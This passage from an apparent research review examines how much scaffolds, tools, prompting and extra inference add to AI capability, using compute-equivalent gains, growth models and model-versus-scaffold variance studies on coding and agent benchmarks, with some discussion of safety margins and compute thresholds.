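The growth models can still give a rough idea of pace if someone supplies a trend in the cost of testing. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. The average trend would give a fall of only about 47-fold over 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year.

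The following calculation is only an illustration and does not come from any of these studies. It assumes that tests per dollar rise 13-fold a year, that the yearly budget is constant, and that each test is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. Under these assumptions, the total number of tests so far, K, soon also grows about 13-fold a year.

With an exponential tail, the best result so far is (ln K)/θ, where a higher θ means that very good results are rarer. Each year therefore adds

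ln(13K)/θ − (ln K)/θ = (ln 13)/θ ≈ 2.56/θ.

With θ = 1 and a thousand initial tests, this constant step raises the best result from 6.9 to 9.5 in the first year (a 37% gain) and to 12.0 in the second (27%). With a Pareto tail, the best result is K^(1/β), so it grows by the same factor, 13^(1/β), each year.

| Yearly rise in tests per dollar | Exponential tail, θ = 1: yearly addition | Pareto tail, β = 4: yearly multiple | Pareto tail, β = 2: yearly multiple |
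|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 1.61 | 1.50 | 2.24 |
| 10-fold | 2.30 | 1.78 | 3.16 |
| 13-fold | 2.56 | 1.90 | 3.61 |

The shape of the tail matters much more than the choice between price estimates. If the number of tests started at a thousand and grew 13-fold a year for five years, the best result would almost triple under the exponential tail, but would rise to about 600 times its starting value under the Pareto tail with β = 2.

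The result also depends on the scale of measurement. If the logarithm of a quantity has an exponential tail, the quantity itself has a Pareto tail. For instance, if the logarithm of the length of task that an agent can complete rises by a constant amount each year, the length itself grows by a constant percentage. Anyone testing these predictions has to choose the scale in advance, because otherwise they can fit either one to the same data.

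In Weitzman's model, which counts useful ideas, the same price trend leads to faster growth. The number of useful combinations per dollar would rise 13-fold a year as long as untested combinations remained plentiful.

All these figures probably overstate the effect of cheaper computation, because a test also has other costs. Suppose a test costs $100, of which $80 is computation and $20 is staff time. If the price of computation falls 13-fold, the total drops to about $26, and tests per dollar rise 3.8-fold. A second 13-fold fall the next year raises them only 1.3-fold, and the total rise can never exceed 5-fold while staff time still costs $20. Roodman's trend is also for a fixed level of performance, so a developer whose system only works with the newest model has to pay that model's price.

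Progress would accelerate if the number of tests grew by a larger factor each year. Under an exponential tail, that factor would have to rise sharply, from 13 to 169, to double the yearly step. If larger budgets alone made total tests grow 60-fold a year, the step would rise only from 2.56 to about 4.1 and then stay there. Under a Pareto tail, any lasting rise in the growth rate of tests also makes the best result grow faster. New ingredients could have a greater effect under either tail, because a better base model may improve the whole distribution the tests draw from.

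### Whether AI can remove the limit on testing

AI agents can already write scaffolds, so they might do both the building and the testing. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications. But testing has to compete with every other use of AI for this capacity. The June 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* describes estimates suggesting that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, is growing much faster than supply.

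Even an enormous number of AI agents couldn't remove the limit by brute force. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound on how many agents could soon exist at nearly 2 billion, if they run on cheap models. If each agent tested a thousand combinations a day for a year, together they could test every possible subset of only 49 components.

AI might matter more by speeding up the search as it improves. Under an exponential tail, each extra unit of performance makes a further improvement e^θ times rarer. Suppose that the same unit also makes AI e^c times as fast at testing new systems. With the 13-fold price trend, and as long as c is smaller than θ, the yearly step becomes

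(ln 13)/(θ − c).

With θ = 1 and c = 0.5, the step doubles to about 5.1 and then stays constant. If c is at least as large as θ, the gain in speed makes up for improvements becoming rarer, and each yearly step is bigger than the last. So AI that builds scaffolds causes runaway progress only if it becomes faster at least as quickly as the remaining improvements become harder to find. The whole testing process has to speed up this much, so a stage that AI can't speed up, such as a laboratory experiment, would limit progress.

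*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) raises a different doubt about which combinations AI would try. In its model, firms choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. Distant ideas are less likely to work together but are more valuable if they do. AI makes distant combinations easier, up to a point. As firms automate more of their research, they increasingly work in areas where data are plentiful, and different firms get similar suggestions from similar tools. Beyond some level of automation, firms therefore choose closer combinations. Under full automation, the best distance for firms is zero, and knowledge stops growing.

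This striking result comes from one assumption. The best distance is proportional to the "power" of AI in research, which the model defines as

m^φ × α^κ × (1 − α)^(1 − κ),

where m is the productivity of AI, α is the share of research tasks that it performs, and φ and κ are constants between 0 and 1. The last term is zero when α is 1, so full automation must give a distance of zero, however capable the AI is. Short of full automation, higher productivity can make up for the loss. With κ = 0.7 and φ = 0.5, for example, raising α from 70% to 99.9% cuts the best distance by about three quarters, but AI that is 19 times as productive would restore it. This uses the basic version of the model, without competition between firms.

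If AI becomes cheaper over time, more firms enter the market and innovators lose their monopolies sooner, so they have less reason to take risks on distant ideas. In a simulation with falling AI prices, Bazzichi and colleagues find slower growth than in their main case, where the price rises with the stock of knowledge. This argument applies to firms that want monopoly profits. It applies less to people who publish scaffolds for free, or to attackers, who may gain from a system even if many others have it.

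Bazzichi and colleagues also describe a rival model by the economist Joshua Gans, in which AI with modest abilities encourages incremental research but more capable AI encourages exploration. They cite some evidence for their own concern, including a finding that AI speeds up drug discovery most for drugs of medium novelty. But that evidence comes from people using AI tools, which is far from full automation. The distance between ideas may not matter much for dangerous capabilities anyway, because even a close combination, such as a familiar scaffold with a slightly better model, could be enough to cause harm.

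### Observations that would separate the predictions

None of the works discussed so far fits a recombinant growth model to measurements of AI capability, so they provide no values of θ, β or c for AI, and the calculations above are not forecasts. To estimate these values, researchers would need records of failed attempts as well as successes. AI developers could keep such records more easily than drug firms or patent offices could.

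- Researchers could keep the base model fixed, try many scaffolds, and plot the best score against the number of attempts. If every tenfold increase in attempts adds the same amount, the tail is exponential, and if it multiplies the score by the same factor, the tail is Pareto. A curve that flattens would suggest a thinner tail, or a ceiling that the base model sets.
- They could count how often a new attempt beats the record. A thousand independent draws produce about 7.5 records on average, and ten thousand produce about 9.8. A developer who sets many more records is probably learning from earlier attempts.
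- If testing capacity is the main limit, a fall in its price should soon lead to more useful systems made from the same parts. If the parts are the limit, improvements should instead cluster after the release of a new base model or an important tool.
- Researchers could measure how much faster agents become at building and testing systems with each improvement in performance. That would give an estimate of c, which they could compare with θ.
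- If Bazzichi and colleagues are right, scaffolds should become more alike as AI designs a larger share of them. If Gans is right, they should become more varied once the AI is capable enough.

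## Estimates of later gains in units of training compute

Testing these predictions, or comparing one add-on with another, requires a common unit for gains in capability. Percentage points don't work well, because ten points on a hard mathematics test may represent far more progress than ten points on a general knowledge quiz. Researchers often estimate instead how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement. Davidson and colleagues call this the compute-equivalent gain.

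### How the conversion works

The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and record its score, p, on a test.
2. Add the enhancement to a model trained with the same compute and record the new score, p*.
3. Estimate the training compute, C′, that a model without the enhancement would need to score p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The definition assumes that developers use their compute as well as possible, with a good balance between model size and the amount of training data.

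For example, suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 40% on a mathematics test, and 55% when it can use a calculator. If each doubling of training compute adds 5 points, the model would need three doublings to reach 55% without the calculator. C′ is then 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the compute-equivalent gain is 8.

The result depends on how much both the calculator and extra training help. If each doubling added only 3 points, the same calculator would have a gain of 32, and if each added 1 point, the gain would be about 33,000. A huge figure may therefore mean only that more training barely improves scores on that test. If no model of any size can do the task without the enhancement, C′ doesn't exist. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues give no figure for many scaffolds, since a bare language model can't run code or operate laboratory equipment.

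### The 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues made the first broad set of these estimates in 2023. They sorted enhancements into five kinds: tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, methods for choosing among several candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. The table gives one example of each, along with its inference compute per answer as a multiple of what the model used before the enhancement.

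| Enhancement | Kind | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use five tools | Tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Chain of thought (asking for step-by-step reasoning) | Prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Scaffold | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 |
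| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Choice of solution | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | Data | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | 1 |

Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, though they required little fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarized the survey for governments as finding that 16 methods improved capabilities about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training resources would. That summary omits how much the gains vary by task. Toolformer's gain was over 20 on factual questions, but it showed no significant improvement in translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

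Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than running experiments, for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. Toolformer, trained with about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, beat GPT-3, trained with about 3.1 × 10²³, so its enhancement was worth at least a 20-fold increase in training compute. This method usually gives only a lower bound, because the larger model would need still more training to catch up. But when a test had several such pairs, they normally kept the one with the highest gain, which pushes the estimates up. Researchers also tend to publish results on tests that suit their methods, which pushes the estimates up further.

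The estimate for chain of thought shows how much these figures can depend on the models and tests used. It came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training data for its size. Extra compute therefore improved performance less than it should have, which made the prompting method look better by comparison. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models from Anthropic, the gain fell from over 9 to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. The eighth gave a meaningless result because the larger model scored worse than the smaller one. Some of the fall may also be because these tests involved less mathematics.

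The survey does not show how gains combine. If the gains multiplied, three enhancements that each matched a 5-fold increase in training compute would together match a 125-fold increase, but Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish when people stack enhancements on the same task. One of their examples, the programming-contest system AlphaCode, supports this. Its developers added six techniques one after another to a model with a billion parameters. The model's success rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six steps slightly lowered the score, and all six together matched only about a 6-fold increase in training compute.

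Controlled experiments on a related question also found modest gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) removed one component at a time from a small language model and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and those whose benefit didn't depend on the model's size reduced it by less than a factor of 10 in total. These were changes to the training method, so the result doesn't directly contradict the survey, but it suggests that estimates shrink when researchers choose the comparison in advance.

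### Experiments and forecasts

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, published an early experiment on this subject in 2024. It built agents from successive versions of GPT-4 and gave them 195 fairly easy tasks, such as fixing a server or estimating a quantity. It had not used any of these tasks to develop the agents.

With a simple scaffold, a version of GPT-4 with only pre-training completed 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had post-trained, completed 30%. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. Success rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple one.

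Only the 8 points from METR's additions count as recombination, since the developer's own post-training produced the rest. METR compares the 26 points from post-training to the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, METR's additions were equivalent to about a twofold increase in training compute (10^(8/26)). This conversion is very rough because the two models differ in more than compute and the true effect of METR's work could be zero.

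METR concluded that dramatically improving an agent may be hard once its developer has fine-tuned the model well for this kind of work, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's limited service and did not try several obvious techniques. However, it spent only a day or two on prompts for the pre-trained model, so the 26 points may overstate the effect of post-training.

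The organisation SaferAI wanted to know how fast such gains accumulate, because a released or stolen model may become more dangerous for years afterwards. Lifland, Becker and Campos wrote *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* for SaferAI, extending the 2023 survey to estimate a trend over time. Their estimates were very rough. They warned that the work contained a lot of guesswork, concluded that the data were insufficient, and called for experiments on how enhancements combine.

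*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal estimate from Anthropic that post-training enhancements improve efficiency 3-fold a year. This multiplies a more than 10-fold yearly increase from larger and more efficient pre-training, so enhancements would account for at most about a third of the total growth, measured in orders of magnitude. But nearly all the enhancements behind the paper's analysis date from 2022 and 2023, which may have been an unusually productive period.

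### Newer measurements

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) applied the same unit to reasoning models. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models, then used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute would have matched a reasoning model's score. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, OpenAI's o1 gained as much over GPT-4o as about 9 times the pre-training compute would have given. Across three science and mathematics tests, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

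Epoch AI splits the roughly 10-fold gain evenly between training and longer thinking, which makes each worth about 3-fold, since 3 × 3 is roughly 10. Ord disputes this split. About 10% of the tests Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. For instance, reasoning models were barely better at guessing where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI also points out that very large gains can correspond to training runs that nobody could carry out, because there isn't enough data.

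The enhancements in the 2023 survey may produce much smaller gains in current models. Many of the survey's figures come from GPT-3, PaLM and other models that are weak by today's standards, and developers now train models to reason in steps and use tools. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests, as a hypothesis about a wider pattern, that this training already provides much of what a specialised scaffold would add, so a stronger model with a basic scaffold tends to perform about as well as one with a specialised scaffold. If the hypothesis is correct, adding the same scaffold today improves performance less because the model starts from a higher baseline.

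The base models have also been improving quickly. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability may have fallen 60-fold per year. At that rate, ordinary progress would match a 5-fold gain in about five months. The estimate depends on subjective weights for different levels of capability. It also describes whole models, so it doesn't measure how much any single enhancement contributed.

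### Trading training compute for inference compute

A developer can often reach the same score with a smaller training run if the model computes for longer on each problem. AlphaCode, which predates reasoning models, is an unusually clear example. According to Davidson and colleagues, a model that generated a million candidate programs per problem beat one that had about 100 times its training compute but generated only a thousand. Generating 1,000 times as many programs therefore more than made up for the smaller training run.

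Whether using more inference instead of a larger training run saves money depends on how much people use the model. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds up the compute for pre-training, post-training and deployment. A tenfold larger training run normally produces a model with about three times as many parameters, so each answer takes about three times as much compute. If training takes 100 units of compute and all later use takes 1, ten times the training raises the total from 101 to about 1,003, while ten times the inference raises it only to 110. If later use takes 1,000 units, ten times the training raises the total from 1,100 to about 4,160, while ten times the inference raises it to 10,100.

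Extra inference is therefore especially attractive to someone who needs only a few answers. A person who misuses an existing model pays nothing towards its training and can spend heavily on one problem without serving millions of users.

Published estimates vary on how much training compute extra inference can replace. Ord's essay, in the version published by the research organisation Forethought, says that 10 times more inference is often as useful as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that 2 to 3 orders of magnitude of extra inference can save about 2 orders of magnitude of training compute. Where a computer can check the answers with little computation, 5 to 6 orders can save 3 to 4. Both sources draw on the same 2023 analysis by Epoch AI, so their estimates are not independent.

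The rate also depends on the kind of training. From a chart that OpenAI published with o1, Ord estimated that raising scores on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80% would take either 100 times more inference or about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that the estimate relies on a few points on a chart with no numbers on one axis. It adds that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that no amount of inference had made possible before, so more inference cannot always replace training.

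A small difference in inference compute can change the ranking of models of similar strength. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

### Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate

Ruiloba Portilla (2026) made a more recent estimate in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* to check Ord's argument that inference could undermine legal limits on training compute. Ruiloba Portilla combined public test results with estimates of each model's training compute, grouped the results by the number of tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group.

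For models released in each half-year, scores rose with the number of tokens used and then levelled off. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens and generally kept improving up to a higher number. At any token budget, models with more training compute scored higher.

Ruiloba Portilla states that using one order of magnitude less training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. The figure comes from GPQA Diamond, where models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, and models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. But these token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, not the factor of 25 that 1.4 orders of magnitude implies, so the correct figure is about 1.2 orders.

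Even 1.2 is probably too high, because it counts tokens, and a smaller model uses less compute per token. Under Ord's rule, the less heavily trained model would use about a third as much compute per token, so the difference in inference compute would be only about 4.5-fold, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. However, the difference in compute per token can be smaller than Ord's rule implies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b but uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token. With that ratio, the exchange rate would be almost exactly one for one.

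The data allow only rough estimates. Each group of models spans half an order of magnitude of training compute, so two models from the groups being compared could differ by anywhere from 3-fold to 30-fold. Most of the training compute figures for closed models are themselves estimates.

The two gpt-oss models, which came out on the same day, allow a cleaner comparison. The larger one scored higher on every test. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, a test of tool use, the smaller model gained more. Extra tokens helped the smaller model least on the harder tests, which suggests the opposite of Ruiloba Portilla's conclusion that inference replaces training most effectively on harder and longer tasks.

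The levelling off is also less certain than it looks, because the averages at different token budgets come from different models. Models that produce many tokens may be weaker, which would flatten the curve even if each model kept improving. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, which worked well for AlphaCode.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, ran six models on five tests. They gave each model larger budgets, which avoided the problem of comparing different models. The last column of the table divides each gain by the logarithm of the factor by which the budget increased.

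| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | About 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | About 1 |
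| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Extra tokens appear to help little on TerminalBench, but only because its usual budget is already close to the maximum. All six models were still improving on it when they reached the limit, as were all ten models the institute had tested on short hacking exercises. On HealthBench, a budget 625 times as large made almost no difference. Returns therefore level off at different budgets on different tests, and for some tests that budget is still unknown.

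The figures for FrontierMath are uncertain because the team used only 12 of its problems. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a problem as solved if any of up to 999 submitted answers was correct, which is reasonable if a user can check each answer but generous if the user has to guess which is right. They report gains in points and don't convert them into training compute, so their results can't be used to check Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate. Newer models generally benefited more from large budgets, which suggests that any fixed rate would soon become outdated.

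### Why a gain in training compute is not a measure of danger

More training tends to improve a model on a wide range of tasks, whereas many enhancements help with only a few. A calculator with a compute-equivalent gain of 8 on a mathematics test doesn't make the model as capable overall as one with eight times the training, and it may not help an attacker. The tests behind these estimates also include few dangerous tasks. In METR's experiment, only two of the 195 tasks concerned cybersecurity, and none concerned biological weapons. METR noted that dangerous tasks might have more room for easy improvement, because OpenAI had probably put less effort into them. Lifland and colleagues recommended measuring dangerous abilities directly.

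The harm a gain makes possible also depends on how capable the model was before it. A tenfold gain may leave a weak model unable to complete any harmful task, while a model that was already close to completing one may need only a twofold gain.

This makes it difficult to turn the estimates into safety margins. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers should apply protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level, to allow for later enhancements. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example. Under that policy, a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and reached a danger threshold if it passed half of the tasks. To decide whether a 10% pass mark leaves enough room for a 5-fold gain, a developer would need to know how success on those tasks rises with training compute.

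## Experiments that vary the model and the scaffold separately

A safety margin for later enhancements also depends on how much a better scaffold adds to a given model. Researchers can measure this by running the same models in several scaffolds. They often report what share of performance comes from the model and what share comes from the scaffold, but these shares may have no single correct value.

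Suppose a developer tests an old and a new model, each in an old and a new scaffold, and gets these success rates:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5% | 15% |
| New model | 30% | 70% |

The new scaffold adds 10 points to the old model and 40 points to the new one. Together, the two upgrades add 65 points, and the credit each gets depends on which comes first. If the developer upgrades the scaffold first, the scaffold gets 10 points and the model 55. If the model comes first, it gets 25 points and the scaffold 40. Averaging the two orders gives 25 points to the scaffold and 40 to the model.

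Of the 65 points, 30 appear only when both the model and the scaffold change. Averaging splits those 30 points equally between the two, which is a reasonable convention. But for someone who already has the new model and wants to know how much the new scaffold will add, the right figure is 40 points.

The size of this joint effect also depends on the scale used to measure success. Statisticians often use log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The new scaffold raises the old model's log-odds by 1.2 and the new model's by 1.7, so the two effects look much more alike on this scale.

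### Evidence from public leaderboards

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in open-source software. In the analysis, the log-odds of solving a task equal the run's ability minus the task's difficulty. Each run's ability is the sum of a model effect, a scaffold effect and an effect specific to the pair. Across all the runs, models accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, scaffolds for 38% and pairs for 9%.

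The 38% is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran only one model. When a company enters its own model in its own scaffold and does well, the data can't show how much of the result came from the model and how much from the scaffold. For such runs, the split depends largely on the statistical method's built-in assumptions.

Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the 35 runs in which each model appears in at least two scaffolds and each scaffold holds at least two models. The model's share rose to 81%, while the scaffold's fell to 14% and the pair's to 5%. These runs cover only ten models and ten scaffolds, so the intervals are wide. The model's runs from 54% to 93%, and the scaffold's runs from 2% to 39%, which just includes the original 38%.

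Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents do at a computer's command line, has much better data. More than half of its models appear in several scaffolds. Over 143 runs, the split was 88% for the model, 8% for the scaffold (with an interval of 4% to 14%) and 4% for the pairing of the two.

A factor that explains a small share of the variance can still have a large effect, because variance squares the differences. In the 35 crossed runs, the standard deviation on the log-odds scale was about 0.9 between scaffolds and 2.3 between models. If the chance of solving a typical task were 50%, a scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise it to about 72%, while a model one standard deviation better would raise it from 50% to about 91%.

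Leaderboards also aren't experiments, because teams choose their models and scaffolds together. Bulut therefore warns against reading any of these effects as causal. The pair effect is also hard to interpret because it mixes real interaction with chance and with unrecorded differences, such as a newer version of the same scaffold.

### Experiments with every combination

Researchers can separate the effects of the model and the scaffold by running every model in every scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) did this with five open-weight models, five scaffolds and 107 medical tasks, such as calculating risk scores and resolving insurance denials, and ran each combination three times. The model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for the remaining 18%.

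In this experiment, better scaffolds mostly prevented lost work, so that the agent delivered an answer at all, and did much less to improve the answers themselves. On two of the four kinds of task, the share of runs that ended with an answer varied by up to 54 points between scaffolds. On questions that the agent answered in every scaffold, scores usually varied by only 2 to 6 points.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three strong open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. Scores varied between scaffolds by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. All nine combinations solved between 84% and 98% of the tasks.

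In this experiment, the model explained only 2.7% of the variance and the scaffold 0.3%. These figures are much smaller than Bulut's because they are shares of a total that also includes differences between easy and hard tasks (32%) and unexplained variation between individual attempts (65%). Without those two parts, the model accounts for about 80% of the remaining variance, the scaffold for 9% and their interaction for 11%.

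| Data | Models | Scaffolds | Model's share | Scaffold's share | Pair's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut, SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 111 | 65 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Bulut, SWE-bench Verified, crossed runs | 10 | 10 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Bulut, Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 55 | 45 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Wang and colleagues, medical tasks | 5 | 5 | 58% | 12% | 12%, plus 18% between repeated runs |
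| Dan and colleagues, after removing task and attempt variation | 3 | 3 | 80% | 9% | 11% |

Most of the tasks that Dan and colleagues used were too easy to reveal much about the scaffolds. On the 51 hardest, Inkling solved 32 in the scaffold OpenCode but only 21 in another called Pi. Kimi K3 had almost the same success rate in Pi as in mini-swe-agent, a minimal scaffold with a single command-line tool, but it used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. A fixed token budget would therefore cover about twice as many solved tasks in Pi.

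Two comparisons of ranges also suggest that the model affects scores more than the scaffold does. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers eight models and four scaffolds, the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffold. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a test called Agents' Last Exam, where scores spanned 16.8 points across twelve models in one scaffold and 4.9 points across five scaffolds around one model. Both comparisons somewhat overstate the difference because they include more models than scaffolds, and a larger group usually has a wider range.

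### Similar models in very different scaffolds

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the scaffold often matters more than the model on long tasks when the models are similarly strong. They collected published cases in which one model's score changed greatly with its scaffold. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold. That 9.5-point gap is about twice the 4.9-point spread among six leading models in the standard scaffold.

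The largest gaps between scaffolds come from a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a scaffold for software repair, and 34% in a general-purpose one. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the gap was nearly 48 points. These gaps may reflect how much an unsuitable scaffold lowers scores rather than how much a good one raises them. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a finding that models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold can score up to 29 points lower in another.

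In their own experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved it by 2.5 to 5. On average, the variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance across models.

That ratio depends heavily on the choice of models and scaffolds. The team picked models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, while the scaffolds ranged from one with no retries or checks to one that checked every step and could return to an earlier state. If the team had added a fourth model that scored 20 points below the average of the other three in every scaffold, the variance across models would have been about four times the variance across scaffolds, even though the scaffolds would have been just as useful.

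Removing models from a comparison can raise the variance across scaffolds relative to the variance across models. In the results of Dan and colleagues, the variance across models is more than four times the variance across scaffolds, but the two are about equal without Inkling. When Wang and colleagues tested how well agents find facts in long patient histories, the variance across scaffolds was 0.64 times the variance across models for all five models, and 1.45 times for three of them. The high ratio that Zhang and colleagues found is useful to a buyer choosing between similar models, but it doesn't show how much of the progress over several generations of models came from scaffolds.

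In their experiment, two models also switched order in 6 of 9 comparisons between scaffolds. Some of those models were only half a point apart, which is one attempt out of 200. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports such reversals too, but Bulut found them in only 2 of 15 comparisons, both with small gaps. Changing the scaffold can therefore easily reorder models that are nearly tied, but there is much less evidence that it can lift a clearly weaker model above a stronger one.

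### Baselines that lack essential information

In *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) report some of the largest scaffold effects. They tested six models in the OpenClaw scaffold on office tasks with simulated email, chat, calendar, document and file services. They then added a prompt of ten general rules, along with instruction files documenting the commands for each service. Without these additions, the models completed 0% to 8% of the ordinary tasks. With both, they completed 39% to 63%, and the top five models were within 10 percentage points of one another.

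Li and colleagues call the low baseline an "information floor", because the agents didn't know how to operate the services. Between 39% and 65% of the baseline runs ended within three steps, and agents without the instruction files made over a thousand errors by inventing commands. The low baseline therefore doesn't show that the models were incapable of the work, since a skilled office worker might do just as badly on an unfamiliar system with no manual.

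Other scaffolds already supplied some of the missing information. OpenAI's Codex has built-in tool definitions, and without the additions GPT-5.4 completed 30% of the tasks in Codex, compared with 1% in OpenClaw. Once the models had both additions, the difference between OpenClaw and the model companies' own scaffolds shrank to 6 points or less. The additions may also help less on new tasks, because Li and colleagues refined them on the same tasks they used for the test.

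For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, either addition alone raised success to roughly 55% to 60%, and adding the second made little difference. Whichever addition came first would therefore get nearly all the credit. In the opening example, by contrast, the new model and the new scaffold increased each other's effect. Averaging over the two orders would hide this difference.

### Scaffolds that do the work themselves

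A scaffold can also raise a score by doing the task in place of the model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had various models write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a relatively weak model. The tests contained 3,900 questions about what characters in a story know, believe and want. Each scaffold-writing model was given 195 example questions with answers and could revise its scaffold any number of times before the final test.

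GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.49 without a scaffold and 0.91 with the best scaffold, which GPT-5.5 wrote. The larger GPT-5.4 scored only 0.62 without a scaffold. However, 0.91 was the best of 57 runs, and the average was 0.76, so a typical scaffold added 0.27 rather than 0.42.

Much of the gain came from ordinary code and rules written for these particular tests. In the best run, code and fixed rules answered 86% of the questions without relying on the weaker model's reasoning. GPT-5.4-mini would have answered about half of the questions correctly anyway, so the 86% is not their share of the gain. In another run, a scaffold by Claude Opus 4.7 handled essentially every question with code and rules and scored 0.88, so a different target model would hardly have changed the score. Across the runs, scaffolds that answered more questions this way tended to score higher.

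The rules worked best on BigToM, whose questions follow templates. The answer often depends on whether a character saw something change, which a program can detect from the wording. On average, code and rules answered about 94% of the BigToM questions, and GPT-5.5's scaffolds scored 100% on the test. On MuMA-ToM, which involves free-form dialogue, code and rules answered only about 36%. The rules also worked on questions the builders had not seen, but those came from the same four tests.

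The scaffolds still gave their users something new, because a strong model did the difficult reasoning once and stored it as a program that anyone could run cheaply with a weaker model. The strong model wasn't essential, since GPT-5.4-mini gained between 0.17 and 0.22 when it wrote its own scaffold. This method seems most useful for narrow, repetitive tasks with a checkable answer, and less useful for work where each case is different.

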